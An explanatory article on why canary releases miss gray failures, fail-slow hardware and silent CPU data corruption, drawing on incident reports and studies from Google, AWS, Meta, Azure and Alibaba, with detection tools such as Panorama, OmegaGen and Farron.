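# Failures that canary releases miss: gray failures, silent data corruption and behavioral regressions in software and AI models

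## What does a canary release test, and what does it assume?

A canary release gradually introduces a change to a running software service. Engineers give the change to a small share of machines or users, the canary, and compare them with the part still running the old version, the control. If the canary does worse, they withdraw the change before it reaches most users. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) traces the name to the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who proposed in 1913 that miners take a caged canary underground to detect dangerous gases. The bird is smaller than a miner and breathes faster, so the gas overcomes it first. The paper describes Google's software for evaluating canaries, which in 2018 was assessing hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

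Companies use canary releases because changes trigger most of their outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts thousands of incident reviews from 2010 to 2017 by what triggered the outage. New program versions account for 37% and new configurations for 31%, while hardware accounts for 2%. Tests before release catch many faults, but a test environment never quite matches the real service. Engineers who use canaries accept that some faults will reach real users and try to keep the number of those users small.

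### The steps of a staged rollout

A staged rollout releases a change in successively larger steps, and engineers or their software can halt it at any step.

A canary release begins with a build, in which a program turns source code into a package that a server (a computer that answers requests over a network) can run. Automated tests then check the package in an environment that customers don't use. Next, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, installs it on "one box", a single machine or something equally small, which typically handles at most ten percent of the requests in its area. This box is the canary, and the machines around it keep the old version and can serve as the control.

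A health signal is any measurement used to decide whether the rollout may continue, such as the share of requests that fail. Google's software collects the same signals from the canary and the control over the same period of at least five minutes, then returns a pass or a fail. Davidovič and Beyer describe the test as whether the canary is "meaningfully worse", so a pass does not show that the service is healthy. The control has to run at the same time as the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that a team that compares the service before and after a Monday release may be comparing a weekend with a working day. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, also prefer a control to fixed limits for failures that build up slowly, because daily and weekly swings in traffic affect both groups.

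The two groups also need separate measurements. Suppose the canary receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. This adds 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one percentage point, to the failure rate of the whole service, which may look like ordinary noise on a service-wide chart, while the 20% is obvious on a chart of the canary alone.

Some damage takes hours to show, so after each stage passes, the rollout waits for a set period, called the bake time, while monitoring continues. AWS typically waits at least one hour after the one-box stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours or more after each later group of regions. The first region has little traffic, so a fault there harms few customers, and the second is busy enough that customers will very likely exercise all the new code. The rollout then widens to several regions at once, and a typical change reaches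 all regions in four or five business days.

If a signal turns bad at any stage, the deployment software restores the previous version. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to roll back immediately and diagnose the fault afterward. Similarly, when a new configuration fails, the system returns to a saved one, called the last known good.

### Why Google prefers a few clear signals

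A service produces far more measurements than anyone can use to judge a canary, including crashes, failed requests, latency (how long a request takes), processor load, memory use and queue length. Google recommends ranking them by how well they indicate a problem that users would notice and keeping the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. For an ordinary web service, it picks latency and the status code in each response, which shows whether the request succeeded. Processor load is a poorer signal because it can rise without making the service worse for users, and operators who see canaries fail for such reasons start to ignore them or switch them off.

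Even HTTP status codes can be ambiguous. A 404 ("not found") can mean that the service has lost a page or that someone posted a broken link on a popular forum. Google suggests excluding 4xx codes from the canary evaluation and checking separately that particular pages exist.

Another reason to use few checks is that each one can block harmless changes. Suppose a change may proceed only if it passes every check, and check *i* passes a harmless change with probability *p*ᵢ. If the checks err independently, a harmless change passes all *n* of them with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, which shrinks with every imperfect check a team adds. In a hypothetical case in Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, three checks together pass 86% of harmless changes, and adding three more lowers the figure to 23%. One of the added checks causes most of the drop, and without it the figure is 76%.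 Meta therefore tries its checks on a configuration that no program reads, which cannot cause harm, and skips the checks that repeatedly fail it. The company has since seen one large problem that a skipped check might have caught.

False alarms matter because they affect how engineers respond to canary results. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which engineers disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version. KL and colleagues report that a year of work on the checks at Meta reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. These are reasons to keep the list of signals short, but a fault that changes none of those signals won't affect the canary's verdict.

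### Code, configuration and data

A change to configuration or data can also break a service, even if its code stays the same. Configuration is the settings a program reads while it runs, such as whether a feature is on or how many requests a customer may make. Data is the material the program works on, such as a price list. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* notes that a new setting can activate a defect already in the code.

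All three kinds can go through a canary, and AWS runs separate pipelines for code and configuration with the same safeguards on each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, lacked the same safeguards for configuration in late 2025, when configuration changes set off two worldwide outages. The first, on November 18, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on December 5, lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications behind its network. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), new software at the time went first to the company's own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback, while configuration changes reached data centers in hundreds of cities within seconds. The November outage began with a data file for the bot-detection software, which skipped every stage because it was distributed as configuration.

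Cloudflare's May 2026 follow-up, also titled *Code Orange*, describes a new system that releases such files and settings gradually. Software that cannot read a new file now keeps using the old one when possible.

Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* singles out databases as complicating rollback. The new version may already have written records in a format that the old version cannot read. AWS tests for this problem before a change reaches customers.

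### Five assumptions

A passing canary is evidence about the canary itself, during the hours it ran and on the signals someone chose to monitor. Applying that result to the whole service requires five assumptions. The examples of these assumptions failing are invented.

1. Failures show in the measured signals. *A shop's new version leaves the sales tax off every bill, quickly and without an error.*
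2. The canary's traffic contains the trigger. *A new form crashes on surnames with an apostrophe, and nobody with such a name reaches the canary.*
3. Harm appears within the bake time. *A program slowly uses up its server's memory and crashes after nine days, but the stage lasted two.*
4. The canary resembles the rest. *The canary machines are all new, and the update fails on old disks.*
5. Canary and control do not affect each other. *The new version overloads a database that both versions use, both slow down equally, and the comparison finds no difference.*

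The first of these rests on the fail-stop assumption, an older idea in the design of reliable computers that a broken component stops or reports an error instead of continuing to work incorrectly. Where this holds, canaries work very well, because the usual signals count crashes and error messages. Google's example of a web service lists correctness among the things one might measure but recommends status codes and latency, and by those two measures a wrong answer delivered promptly is a success. Microsoft partly addresses this by telling teams to watch usage figures too, in case the absence of complaints and alarms is hiding a problem. Usage figures would help if customers gave up and left, but not with the missing sales tax or with a gray failure, in which some users of a component are affected by a problem while its failure detector reports it healthy, unless those users changed their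 habits enough to show in the figures.

A canary that receives less traffic needs more time to reveal a fault. Google points out that a handful of queries is a poor test of a service whose users make many different kinds of request, and that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour will probably miss them. AWS can make a stage wait until customers have called a given function a minimum number of times, such as a hundred. This ensures that the new code has run, but not that it has received the input that breaks it, and a rare failure may need far more requests than a small canary serves. Longer stages help, but a team that releases twenty times a day cannot test each release for a week. AWS waits longest in the early stages and shortens the wait as confidence grows, while Microsoft recommends lengthening the wait with each group to cover more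 time zones and daily usage patterns. Microsoft's approach seems safer when later groups differ a lot from earlier ones, and AWS's when the groups are similar.

A canary should resemble the rest of production, but it should also limit the harm from a bad change, and these aims conflict. A failure does a company the least damage when it reaches only staff and non-paying customers. Cloudflare starts with these groups, but they may not use the service as a large paying customer does. AWS tries to meet both aims in turn by releasing to a quiet region first and then to a busy one. Microsoft invites some outside customers into its canary regions to make usage there more typical, then runs a pilot phase on a wider range of hardware, since a fault in storage software, for example, may depend on the machine it runs on. An unrepresentative canary can also cause false alarms, because one that happens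 to run on an overloaded machine will look bad even if the change is harmless.

The fifth assumption, isolation, can easily fail because the canary and control usually share databases, networks and other services. In a subtle case Google describes, a user's first request goes to the canary, the canary's reply changes what the user sends next, and that second request goes to the control. Google recommends checking the whole service against absolute limits as well as comparing the two groups, so that an equal decline in both still raises an alarm.

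Google also offers a simple model, with a warning about its flaws, in which the harm from a bad canary is proportional to its share of traffic. Shared services can break that proportionality. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes test versions of a recommendation system at Meta that processed recorded requests but could call services that real users depended on. These were pre-release experiments, not canaries, but a canary can cause damage in the same way. One test version sent wrongly shaped input to a shared prediction service, and the machines that received it could not serve anyone until they restarted. The harm from such a fault depends on how many machines the traffic reaches, because a single bad request can disable a machine.

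*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine "interactive complexity" with "tight coupling". Nygard (2007), in a blog post named after the book, explains interactive complexity as internal links that operators cannot see, through which a single cause has several effects, some seemingly unrelated to it. In Perrow's table, tight coupling means that processing cannot wait, the order of steps is fixed and there is little slack. Cloudflare's November outage had both. The faulty file spread in seconds, and it also disabled a tool that tells humans from bots. Cloudflare used that tool on its own login page, so many customers could not log in to change their settings when they needed to. A staged rollout loosens the coupling by putting hours or days between a change and its full effect, which gives people time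 to stop it, but it leaves the hidden links in place. Brooker (2022), an engineer who writes about large systems, observes that a new component in an old system can change the behavior of the whole. A canary reveals such a change only if the interaction occurs while the canary is running.

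## How can a system be broken while its monitors call it healthy?

A health check tests a service from one place, but users usually connect from somewhere else. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service that works well from inside the data center, where the probes run, while users outside have spent an hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall. The probes' readings are accurate for the path they test, but that path doesn't go through the firewall.

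In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) used incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, to model cases where a system is broken but its monitors report it as healthy. They judge from first-hand experience, not a count, that gray failure caused most of the incidents they saw there.

### Four combinations of verdicts

In the model, the system provides a service, such as storage or networking. The observer is the software that checks the system by sending probes or collecting reports. The reactor acts on the observer's findings, for example by restarting a machine or routing traffic around it. The applications, or apps, are everything that uses the system, including websites, other services and people. These are roles, so one program can be both observer and reactor.

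Whether an app's requests succeed, fail or take too long is also evidence of the system's health. A gray failure occurs when at least one app's requests indicate that the system is unhealthy while the observer reports it as healthy. Huang and colleagues call this disagreement differential observability.

| | Every app finds the system healthy | At least one app finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Observer finds it healthy | Healthy, or a minor fault with no visible effect yet | Gray failure |
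| Observer finds it unhealthy | Backup parts hide a real fault from users, or the alarm is false | A crash or another obvious failure |

The reactor acts only in the bottom row. A crash hurts users but starts a repair, whereas a gray failure can continue until someone complains. A system's place in the table can also change over time. For example, a program with a memory leak gradually uses up its machine's memory. At first nobody notices the fault, and then the program becomes slow for its users. The observer detects the problem only when the program finally crashes.

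In a canary release, the health signals are the observer, and the deployment software is the reactor. If a new version causes a gray failure on the canary, the health signals don't show it, so the deployment software installs the faulty version on the next group of machines.

Taken literally, the definition is so broad that a single customer whose own program is faulty could put all of Azure in the top right cell. Engineers who use the model still have to decide whose complaints count.

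### A storage node low on space

Azure's storage service keeps customers' data on machines called extent nodes. A program called the stream manager tracks which nodes are healthy and acts as both observer and reactor. The apps are customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one), which read and write their disks over the network.

In the incident that Huang and colleagues describe, one node ran low on free blocks, the units of space in which it stores data. According to *Gray failure* (2017), a blog summary of the paper, a bug kept the manager from detecting the shortage. The manager still listed the node as healthy, so writes kept arriving, and some virtual machines got errors when they used their disks. The system was now in gray failure. Eventually the node crashed under the load, and for a moment both the manager and the apps detected the failure. Then the node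 rebooted with its disk as full as before. The manager listed it as healthy again because it was running, and the sequence repeated.

After several rounds, the manager classed the node as broken and removed it. The service then made new copies of the node's data on the remaining nodes (re-replication), which used up their free space. More nodes ran short of space and went through the same cycle, leading to a cascading failure.

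The manager's actions suit other kinds of fault. A reboot clears many software problems and removing a dying machine protects the data, but neither creates free space. The cascade at the end doesn't really depend on gray failure, since losing any node from a nearly full cluster would put pressure on the rest. Still, the gray failure hid the shortage while it was confined to one machine and people could have dealt with it easily.

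### A ZooKeeper leader that answered while every write hung

ZooKeeper is open-source software that other programs use to agree on shared facts, such as which machine is in charge of a task. One of its servers is the leader and the others are followers. To make a change, the leader proposes it to the followers, waits for enough of them to acknowledge it, and then commits it. The servers also exchange heartbeats, short messages sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still running. If the leader's heartbeats stop, the followers elect a new leader.

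In a later talk, also titled *Gray Failure*, Huang and Li (2024) trace how this design failed in one company's cluster. The leader was sending a copy of its data to another server. It locked each record while writing it to the network, so that nothing could change the record halfway through. When the network connection faltered, the write stalled with the lock still held, and clients' write requests piled up behind the lock.

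The leader sent heartbeats from a separate thread (a part of the program that runs independently of the rest) that did not need the lock. Followers therefore kept receiving heartbeats and never elected a new leader. Clients could still read data. The frozen leader also returned the normal reply, "imok", to "ruok", the ZooKeeper command operators use to check whether a server is all right.

Dong, Hua and colleagues report in *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* that engineers at PagerDuty, which ran the cluster, needed five months to diagnose the failure. They point out that a completely dead network card would have done less harm, because it would also have stopped the heartbeats and the followers would have elected a working leader. ZooKeeper's developers fixed the bug by copying the record while holding the lock, then releasing the lock before sending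 the copy.

Azure's virtual machines had a similar weakness. A program on each physical computer collected heartbeats from the virtual machines over a local channel. When a virtual machine lost its network connection, its heartbeats kept arriving even though the customer could no longer log in. Recovery began only when a customer reported the problem. In both cases, the heartbeat showed that a process was running but did not depend on the part that had broken.

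### Why spare parts don't cure it

Engineers usually protect a service against broken parts by giving it more parts than it needs. Data-center networks do this with core switches, the devices that carry traffic between distant groups of machines. If a core switch crashes, the routing software sends traffic through the others. But if it only drops some packets (small pieces of data), its neighbors still detect a working switch and keep sending traffic through it.

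Some services are much more exposed to such a switch than others. A search engine may answer one query by sending requests to many machines and waiting for all the replies. Suppose that each request takes one of *n* paths at random, and that one path is dropping packets. A single request avoids the bad path with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the chance that at least one of *m* requests uses it is

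1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*.

If one of 100 paths is bad and a search sends 100 requests, each over a random path, the chance that at least one request hits the bad path is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A simple web server that sends one request has only a 1% chance of hitting it. The web server's operators might therefore never notice a fault that slows most searches.

Huang and colleagues conclude that extra switches, which improve availability when switches crash, can make the slowest responses slower when switches fail quietly. In a larger network, a search's requests spread over more switches, so the search is more likely to touch a faulty one. If each switch independently has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, a search that sends 100 requests has about a 1% chance of touching a faulty switch in a network of 10 switches, about 6% with 100 switches and about 9% with 1,000. The chance levels off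 just below 10%, since 100 requests cannot use more than 100 switches.

### What studies of real failures found

*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 partial failures, in which a process keeps running but loses some of its functions. The researchers sampled high-priority bug reports from five widely used open-source systems, 20 from each. In 48 cases, some function got stuck, as in the ZooKeeper incident. In 17, an operation became extremely slow, and in 13, a module stopped its normal work or carried on after an error it could not handle. Another 15 silently lost or corrupted data or produced wrong results.

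Lou and colleagues found that the median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours, and that in 68 cases the process could not recover by itself. They also found that 71 of the failures needed a specific trigger, such as a corrupt message, a failing disk or a fault in another process, so a canary that never encountered the trigger would pass.

Hardware can also fail without stopping. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 101 reports from 12 institutions of hardware that kept running far below its normal speed. In one cluster, a network card dropped from a gigabit to a kilobit per second. Jobs waiting for the card kept their places on healthy machines, so new jobs could not start, and all 100 machines slowed down.

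The slow part was often not the faulty one. External factors such as heat or poor power supply accounted for 39% of the root causes. In one case a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. In another, an operator rocking in an office chair repeatedly popped drives out of the storage cluster next to it. Engineers pinpointed only 1% of the faults within minutes, while 17% took months, and for 45% the time is unknown. The collection later grew to 114 reports, according to *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026). The engineers wrote up incidents they still remembered vividly, so severe and puzzling cases are probably overrepresented.

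Neither study can show how common these failures are, because unnoticed failures go unreported. Dong and colleagues later studied 48 failures that slow disks or network devices caused in five software systems, and found that a single slow device was enough to cause 89.6% of them. In one case, a storage machine with a slow disk delayed the next machine in a chain, and the software excluded that second machine even though it was healthy. People can also blame the wrong component. Huang and colleagues recall teams at Azure blaming each other because none of them had clear evidence of the cause.

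In *One-Size-Fits-None*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that no single limit on how slow a component may become works for all systems. They slowed one machine in small clusters running six systems. A network delay of one millisecond reduced throughput (work done per second) by more than a quarter in Cassandra, HBase and Kafka, which store data or pass messages. CockroachDB and etcd, two other data stores, had a similar drop only when the delay reached about 100 milliseconds.

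More severe faults sometimes did less harm. Kafka lost 74% of its throughput with a 10-millisecond delay but 68% with a one-second delay. In etcd, performance improved when the leader lost more packets, because the heartbeats then failed and the other machines elected a new leader. Lu and colleagues wrote a software library that adjusts its limits to recent behavior. In two systems, it reduced the performance loss by an average of 65% compared with fixed limits.

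AI training is sensitive to slow machines because thousands of processors (GPUs) wait for each other at every step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, where 59% of large training jobs had a machine that lagged behind, and the affected jobs took about 35% longer on average. A second study it cites found lagging in 42.5% of jobs but attributed this mostly to unevenly divided work, so a slow job is weak evidence of faulty hardware. *Guard* (2026) describes a monitoring system that finds slow machines that standard stress tests often miss. The system reduced the variation in performance between training runs from 20% to 1%.

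The software that delivers AI models to users can also fail without reporting an error. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes responses that return a success status code even though the software has dropped part of the conversation or substituted a cheaper model. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which is about AI agents, uses "fail-plausible" for cases where the observer receives a convincing but false signal.

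### Using callers as observers

Huang and colleagues consider it infeasible to fix this by having the observer measure what every app experiences, because a cloud's many customers use it in different ways. They suggest approximating that by taking more kinds of measurements, running probes that imitate common uses, combining reports from many places and tracking trends over time.

Azure uses trends to detect memory leaks. Huang and Li describe its detection system, RESIN, which counts how many machines have a given program in each range of memory use. It raises an alert when a count rises more than three standard deviations above its usual average. A few busy machines barely affect the count, but a leak gradually moves many machines into the higher ranges. Azure recorded a 41-fold drop in virtual machine reboots caused by low memory. Azure also has Gandalf, a system that combines evidence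 from the whole fleet, partly because watching each cluster separately would miss a fault that is minor in each one but serious in total.

Adding more measurements doesn't help if engineers can't set the alarm correctly. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) cites an AWS outage that began with a memory leak. AWS monitored memory use, but no alarm went off because engineers had found it hard to choose a threshold for a system whose normal memory use kept changing.

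They argue that a component's callers, the programs that send it requests, often have better evidence of its health. In the ZooKeeper incident, a Cassandra process was getting repeated timeouts, and followers that asked the leader for data were getting errors. But developers usually write callers to handle an error by retrying or using an old answer, without reporting it to anything that could act on it.

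Their tool, Panorama, adds the missing reports. Before deployment, it finds the places in a program's source code where the program calls another component and inserts code to record the result. Each record names the caller, the component and the task in progress. While the system runs, Panorama shares these records among the machines that deal with the same component. To judge the component's health, it groups the records by caller and task, favors recent ones and uses a majority rule, so a problem in a single caller is unlikely to make a healthy component look faulty.

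Queues make failures harder to detect. A caller can successfully add a request to a queue even if the component that should process it is dead. A simple monitoring tool would count that success as a sign of health. Panorama can instead mark the request as pending until there is evidence of its outcome.

Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 real gray failures in four systems, and Panorama detected all of them within seven seconds. Three existing detectors found only one of the 15 within five minutes, and that one took 86 seconds. Panorama increased latency by less than 3% and reduced throughput by a similar amount. During 25 hours of normal operation with ZooKeeper, 705 of its 797,219 verdicts were false alarms, all in the first 22 seconds while the system was starting.

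These results are very good, but they come from tests on 20 machines, with failures severe enough to show clearly in the callers' records. When the researchers overloaded many followers at once, Panorama wrongly reported the leader as unhealthy, because so many of the processes reporting on it had the same problem. A shared network fault could presumably cause the same error.

### Watchdogs made from the program itself

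Callers cannot observe work that a program does only for itself, such as tidying its stored data. To check such work, Lou and colleagues built OmegaGen, which uses a program's source code to generate a watchdog, a small checker that runs alongside the program and tests whether its parts still function.

OmegaGen finds the code that runs continuously and picks out the operations most likely to fail in production, such as writing to a disk, using the network or waiting for a lock. It discards nearly everything else and turns what remains into checkers for a watchdog. At run time, the checkers receive copies of the program's current data and repeat the risky operations in the same process. They write to separate test files so they don't damage the real ones. If an operation returns an error or exceeds a time limit (four seconds by default), the watchdog can repeat the check before raising an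 alarm.

For the frozen ZooKeeper leader, the generated checker tried to write a record, got stuck in the same way as the leader and exposed the fault in about four seconds. In a Cassandra case, a checker ran into a bad disk before the main program did. The watchdogs detected 20 of 22 real failures, in a median of 4.2 seconds, and narrowed down the location of 18. The best hand-written detector found 11. The watchdogs also exposed an unknown bug in the newest version of ZooKeeper, where developers had fixed the original lock problem but missed a similar one nearby.

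The watchdogs reduced throughput by 5.0% to 6.6% and raised average latency by 9.3% to 12.2%. Lou and colleagues suggest running them on only some machines to limit this overhead. The canary would be a natural place, since a new version is most likely to reveal a new fault there. They also note that the watchdogs rarely catch silent errors. A checker can detect a stalled write but can't determine what the program should have written, so it usually misses wrong results, including those from faulty processors.

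Developers can look for some of these bugs before release by injecting faults. Legolas, the testing tool in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024), found 20 new bugs in the latest releases of six systems that developers had already tested extensively.

### When a deeper check prolongs the outage

Because heartbeats miss so much, engineers may want a health check to test everything a program needs, including its database connection, but such a check can prolong an outage. This happened on September 29, 2026, in the Sweden Central region of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud (Azure, 2026).

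At 09:38 UTC, during a busy time of day, a planned deployment of an internal service began and cleared the service's caches, which store recent answers for reuse. Two other defects made most lookups bypass the caches anyway. By about 10:00, a backend service that provides customer account information was getting roughly 20 times its normal traffic. Its responses slowed, so connections stayed open longer and clients retried their requests. Soon the machines could not open any more network connections.

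The health check for each instance (running copy) of the backend tested whether the instance could connect to the database. Without free connections, instances failed the check, and the platform automatically restarted them. The remaining instances had to handle more traffic, so they became more overloaded and failed too. Engineers confirmed at 13:55 that the database was healthy. They tried changing the number of instances and adding processing power and memory, but the restarts continued. At 15:40 they changed the check to no longer need a remote connection, and by 15:58 the service had recovered. Customers had experienced failures for almost six hours, and Azure names the health check as the main reason the incident lasted so long.

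This was not a gray failure, because the service was unhealthy according to both the observer and the customers. The reactor made the failure worse, much as in the storage incident. A restart can free a stuck thread, but it doesn't reduce a surge in traffic.

A day later, Azure had an incident because a health check was too shallow. During a gradual update of ExpressRoute gateways, which link customers' private networks to Azure, the check counted restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routing information. The update therefore moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost their connection because neither gateway could route their traffic. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch the routing information, the gateways returned to their last known good configuration.

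Azure has removed the database from the first check and plans to add routing information to the second by March 2027. Both changes make sense because the checks control different actions. A check that triggers a restart should fail only for faults that a restart can repair. A check that allows a rollout to continue can test much more, because a false alarm delays the release but leaves the working machines running.

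## Why do faulty processors escape both factory tests and canaries?

Heartbeats, watchdogs and callers' reports can reveal a component that stalls, slows down or returns an error. A faulty processor may instead finish a calculation on time, report success and return the wrong number. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware produces or stores a wrong result without raising an error. *Cores that don't count*, by Govindaraju and other Google engineers (2021), points out that most system software relies on processors being fail-stop, meaning that they either compute correctly or stop. For decades this assumption was close enough to the truth for any chip that had passed its factory tests.

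### How a defect changes an answer

A server's central processor (CPU) has several cores, each of which can run a program by itself. The cores do arithmetic with transistors, tiny switches that number in the billions on one chip. In a multiplication, signals pass through long chains of transistors and must reach the end before the next tick of the chip's clock. If one transistor is slightly weak, a signal can arrive late and cause a bit flip, in which the core records a 0 instead of a 1 or the reverse.

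*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how such defects arise in the chips that Meta uses. A design may have a flaw that matters only in a rare state, or the factory may etch some transistors unevenly. Some chips pass the factory's tests but go wrong after weeks or months of use. Heavily used circuits can wear out before the rest, and very old chips wear out altogether.

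A weak transistor causes errors only under certain conditions. Each instruction (a basic operation such as multiplying two numbers) uses particular circuits, so programs that don't use the faulty circuit run correctly. Whether the circuit fails also depends on the data, which determine which transistors switch, and on temperature and voltage, which change how fast they switch. No factory can test every combination. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years.

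The chip raises no error when it miscalculates because it has nothing to compare the result with. Memory is easier to protect because a computer can store a few extra bits with each piece of data, called an error-correcting code (ECC), and use them later to check whether the data have changed. A multiplication produces a new number, and the only general way to check it is to repeat the calculation or do it a different way.

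### Meta's missing files

In Meta's best-known case, the fault first appeared as missing data. Meta compresses files that nobody is reading and decompresses them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software calculates its size and skips the file if the result is zero, since a valid file can't be empty. On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned zero for a file that had contents, so the software skipped the file and wrote nothing to the output database. According to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale*, the loss was noticed only when an application could not recover files that were on its list.

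The job ran across many machines, and the error came and went. Engineers turned on detailed logging for every step on every machine, which led them to a single computer whose system logs showed nothing wrong. The program still failed only some of the time because it ran in several threads. When the engineers restricted it to one thread, the failures became regular. The fault was in core 59 and affected a function that raises one number to the power of another, but only for certain inputs.

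| Calculation (whole-number part) | Result on core 59 | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^53 | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1^78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1^107 | 32,809 | 26,854 |
| 1.1^−3 | 1 | 0 |

The engineers still had to find the instruction responsible. The program was in Scala, which the computer translates into machine instructions as the program runs, so the usual debugging tool could not step through it. They instead printed out all 430,000 lines of machine instructions and cut them down to 60 that still produced the error. Running this short program on other machines exposed more faulty CPUs. Dixit and colleagues report that over 18 months of testing, Meta found hundreds of them among hundreds of thousands of machines.

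### How many chips are faulty

Google calls a core that develops this behavior "mercurial". Its engineers noticed the problem when a large data-analysis program began to give wrong answers after a small code change. The change was correct, but it made heavier use of rarely used instructions, which a few machines executed incorrectly. Google reports a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

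The most precise figures for CPUs come from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than a million CPUs in 28 data centers over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer. They found 3.61 faulty CPUs per 10,000, or about one in 2,800, and the manufacturer confirmed every fault they counted.

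| When Alibaba ran the test | Faulty CPUs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data center | 0.18 |
| After installing a new system, before use | 2.306 |
| During regular tests in service | 0.348 |

The manufacturer had already shipped all of these chips. The last row is the most worrying, because those CPUs had passed Alibaba's tests before use, and some had also passed several rounds of regular tests. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across chip designs, and newer designs were no better.

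Wang and colleagues studied 27 of the faulty CPUs in detail. About half had a single bad core, and in the rest every core was affected. Some CPUs failed only one of the 633 tests. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, a longer account of the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also reports a CPU that failed 94 of them.

Some faults are easy to reproduce. When a CPU failed a test, the error occurred more than once a minute in 51.2% of such CPU-test pairs. The rarest errors appeared about once in 100 minutes, and many of these depended on heat. On six of the 27 CPUs, error frequency rose exponentially with temperature. One CPU idled at about 45°C and made a particular error only above 59°C, which is still within its normal range. Several days of testing below 59°C never produced the error.

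A faulty chip can also pass when it is cool during testing, then fail in a busy server where it runs hotter. One bad core failed only when neighboring cores were busy, because they shared its cooling. Another CPU failed a test only if a more demanding test had run just before it. On a third, errors became rarer after an update made the test software more efficient, so it produced less heat.

Faulty processors often produce answers that are only slightly wrong. In double precision, a common format for decimals, 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%, too little for a check for implausible values to catch. But 40.2% of the errors in 32-bit integers, a format for whole numbers, changed the value by more than 100%.

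### Why a canary is the wrong instrument

A canary compares two versions of a program, but this kind of fault belongs to a machine. If the canary doesn't include a faulty machine, it can't reveal how the new version behaves on one. When a fraction *p* of chips is defective, a canary of *n* machines with one chip each contains no defective chip with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

About one chip in 1,000 is defective in Alibaba's worst chip design, and ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of AI case studies, reports that Meta finds about the same rate in its newer AI hardware. At that rate, a canary of 100 machines has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing no defective chip. It would need about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of including at least one. At the lower rate that Alibaba finds in regular tests, after screening has removed most of the bad chips, a canary of 100 machines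 would contain no defective chip 99.7% of the time.

Suppose a release is correct but, like Google's, uses a rare instruction more often. In a fleet of 100,000 machines with one defective chip per 1,000, about 100 machines are faulty. If the instruction depends on the circuit that is defective in those chips, the canary will probably pass, and the full rollout will then make all 100 machines run the instruction more often.

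Including a faulty machine in the canary doesn't help much either, since the usual health signals don't detect a wrong answer that arrives on time. If the fault does cause crashes, the canary fails and the engineers roll back a good version. The crashes then stop because the old version rarely uses the bad circuit, so the rollback seems to confirm that the new code was at fault, and the defective chip stays in service. A faulty machine in the control group could also make a bad release look acceptable. Repeating the canary on different machines would reveal these errors, but testing the machines themselves is more direct.

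### What it costs to find a bad chip

Dixit and colleagues describe three ways to test a fleet. Operators can test machines already out of service for maintenance, which adds little overhead but reaches a machine only when it needs other work. They can take every machine out of service on a schedule, such as every 15 days, and lose its capacity during the test. Or they can run very short tests alongside live work, which cover the fleet more often but must be small enough not to slow the programs customers are using. Meta has used versions of all three.

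Alibaba tested each CPU in service every three months. A round took 10.55 hours, or 0.488% of the machine's time, split equally among 633 test programs. This was wasteful, since 560 of the programs never found a fault in one group of tens of thousands of CPUs.

Wang and colleagues designed a replacement called Farron, which gives more time to test programs that have found faults before and that cover the features a customer's application uses. It also warms up the CPU and tests all its cores at once, to expose errors that occur only at high temperatures. A round of testing takes 1.02 hours on average.

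Farron handles the rarest heat-dependent errors by keeping the CPU cool. It briefly slows the application when the temperature exceeds a limit, which it raises if the application normally runs hotter. In simulated work on faulty CPUs, slowing the application for less than a second per hour on average kept the temperature below 59°C and prevented the errors. If only one or two cores are bad, Farron disables them and keeps using the others.

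On six faulty CPUs, Farron had a total overhead of between 0.017% and 0.145% of machine time and found a larger share of the known errors than the old method did. But Alibaba's tests had already exposed these faults. A new kind of defect might well show up in one of the programs that Farron now runs only when there is time to spare.

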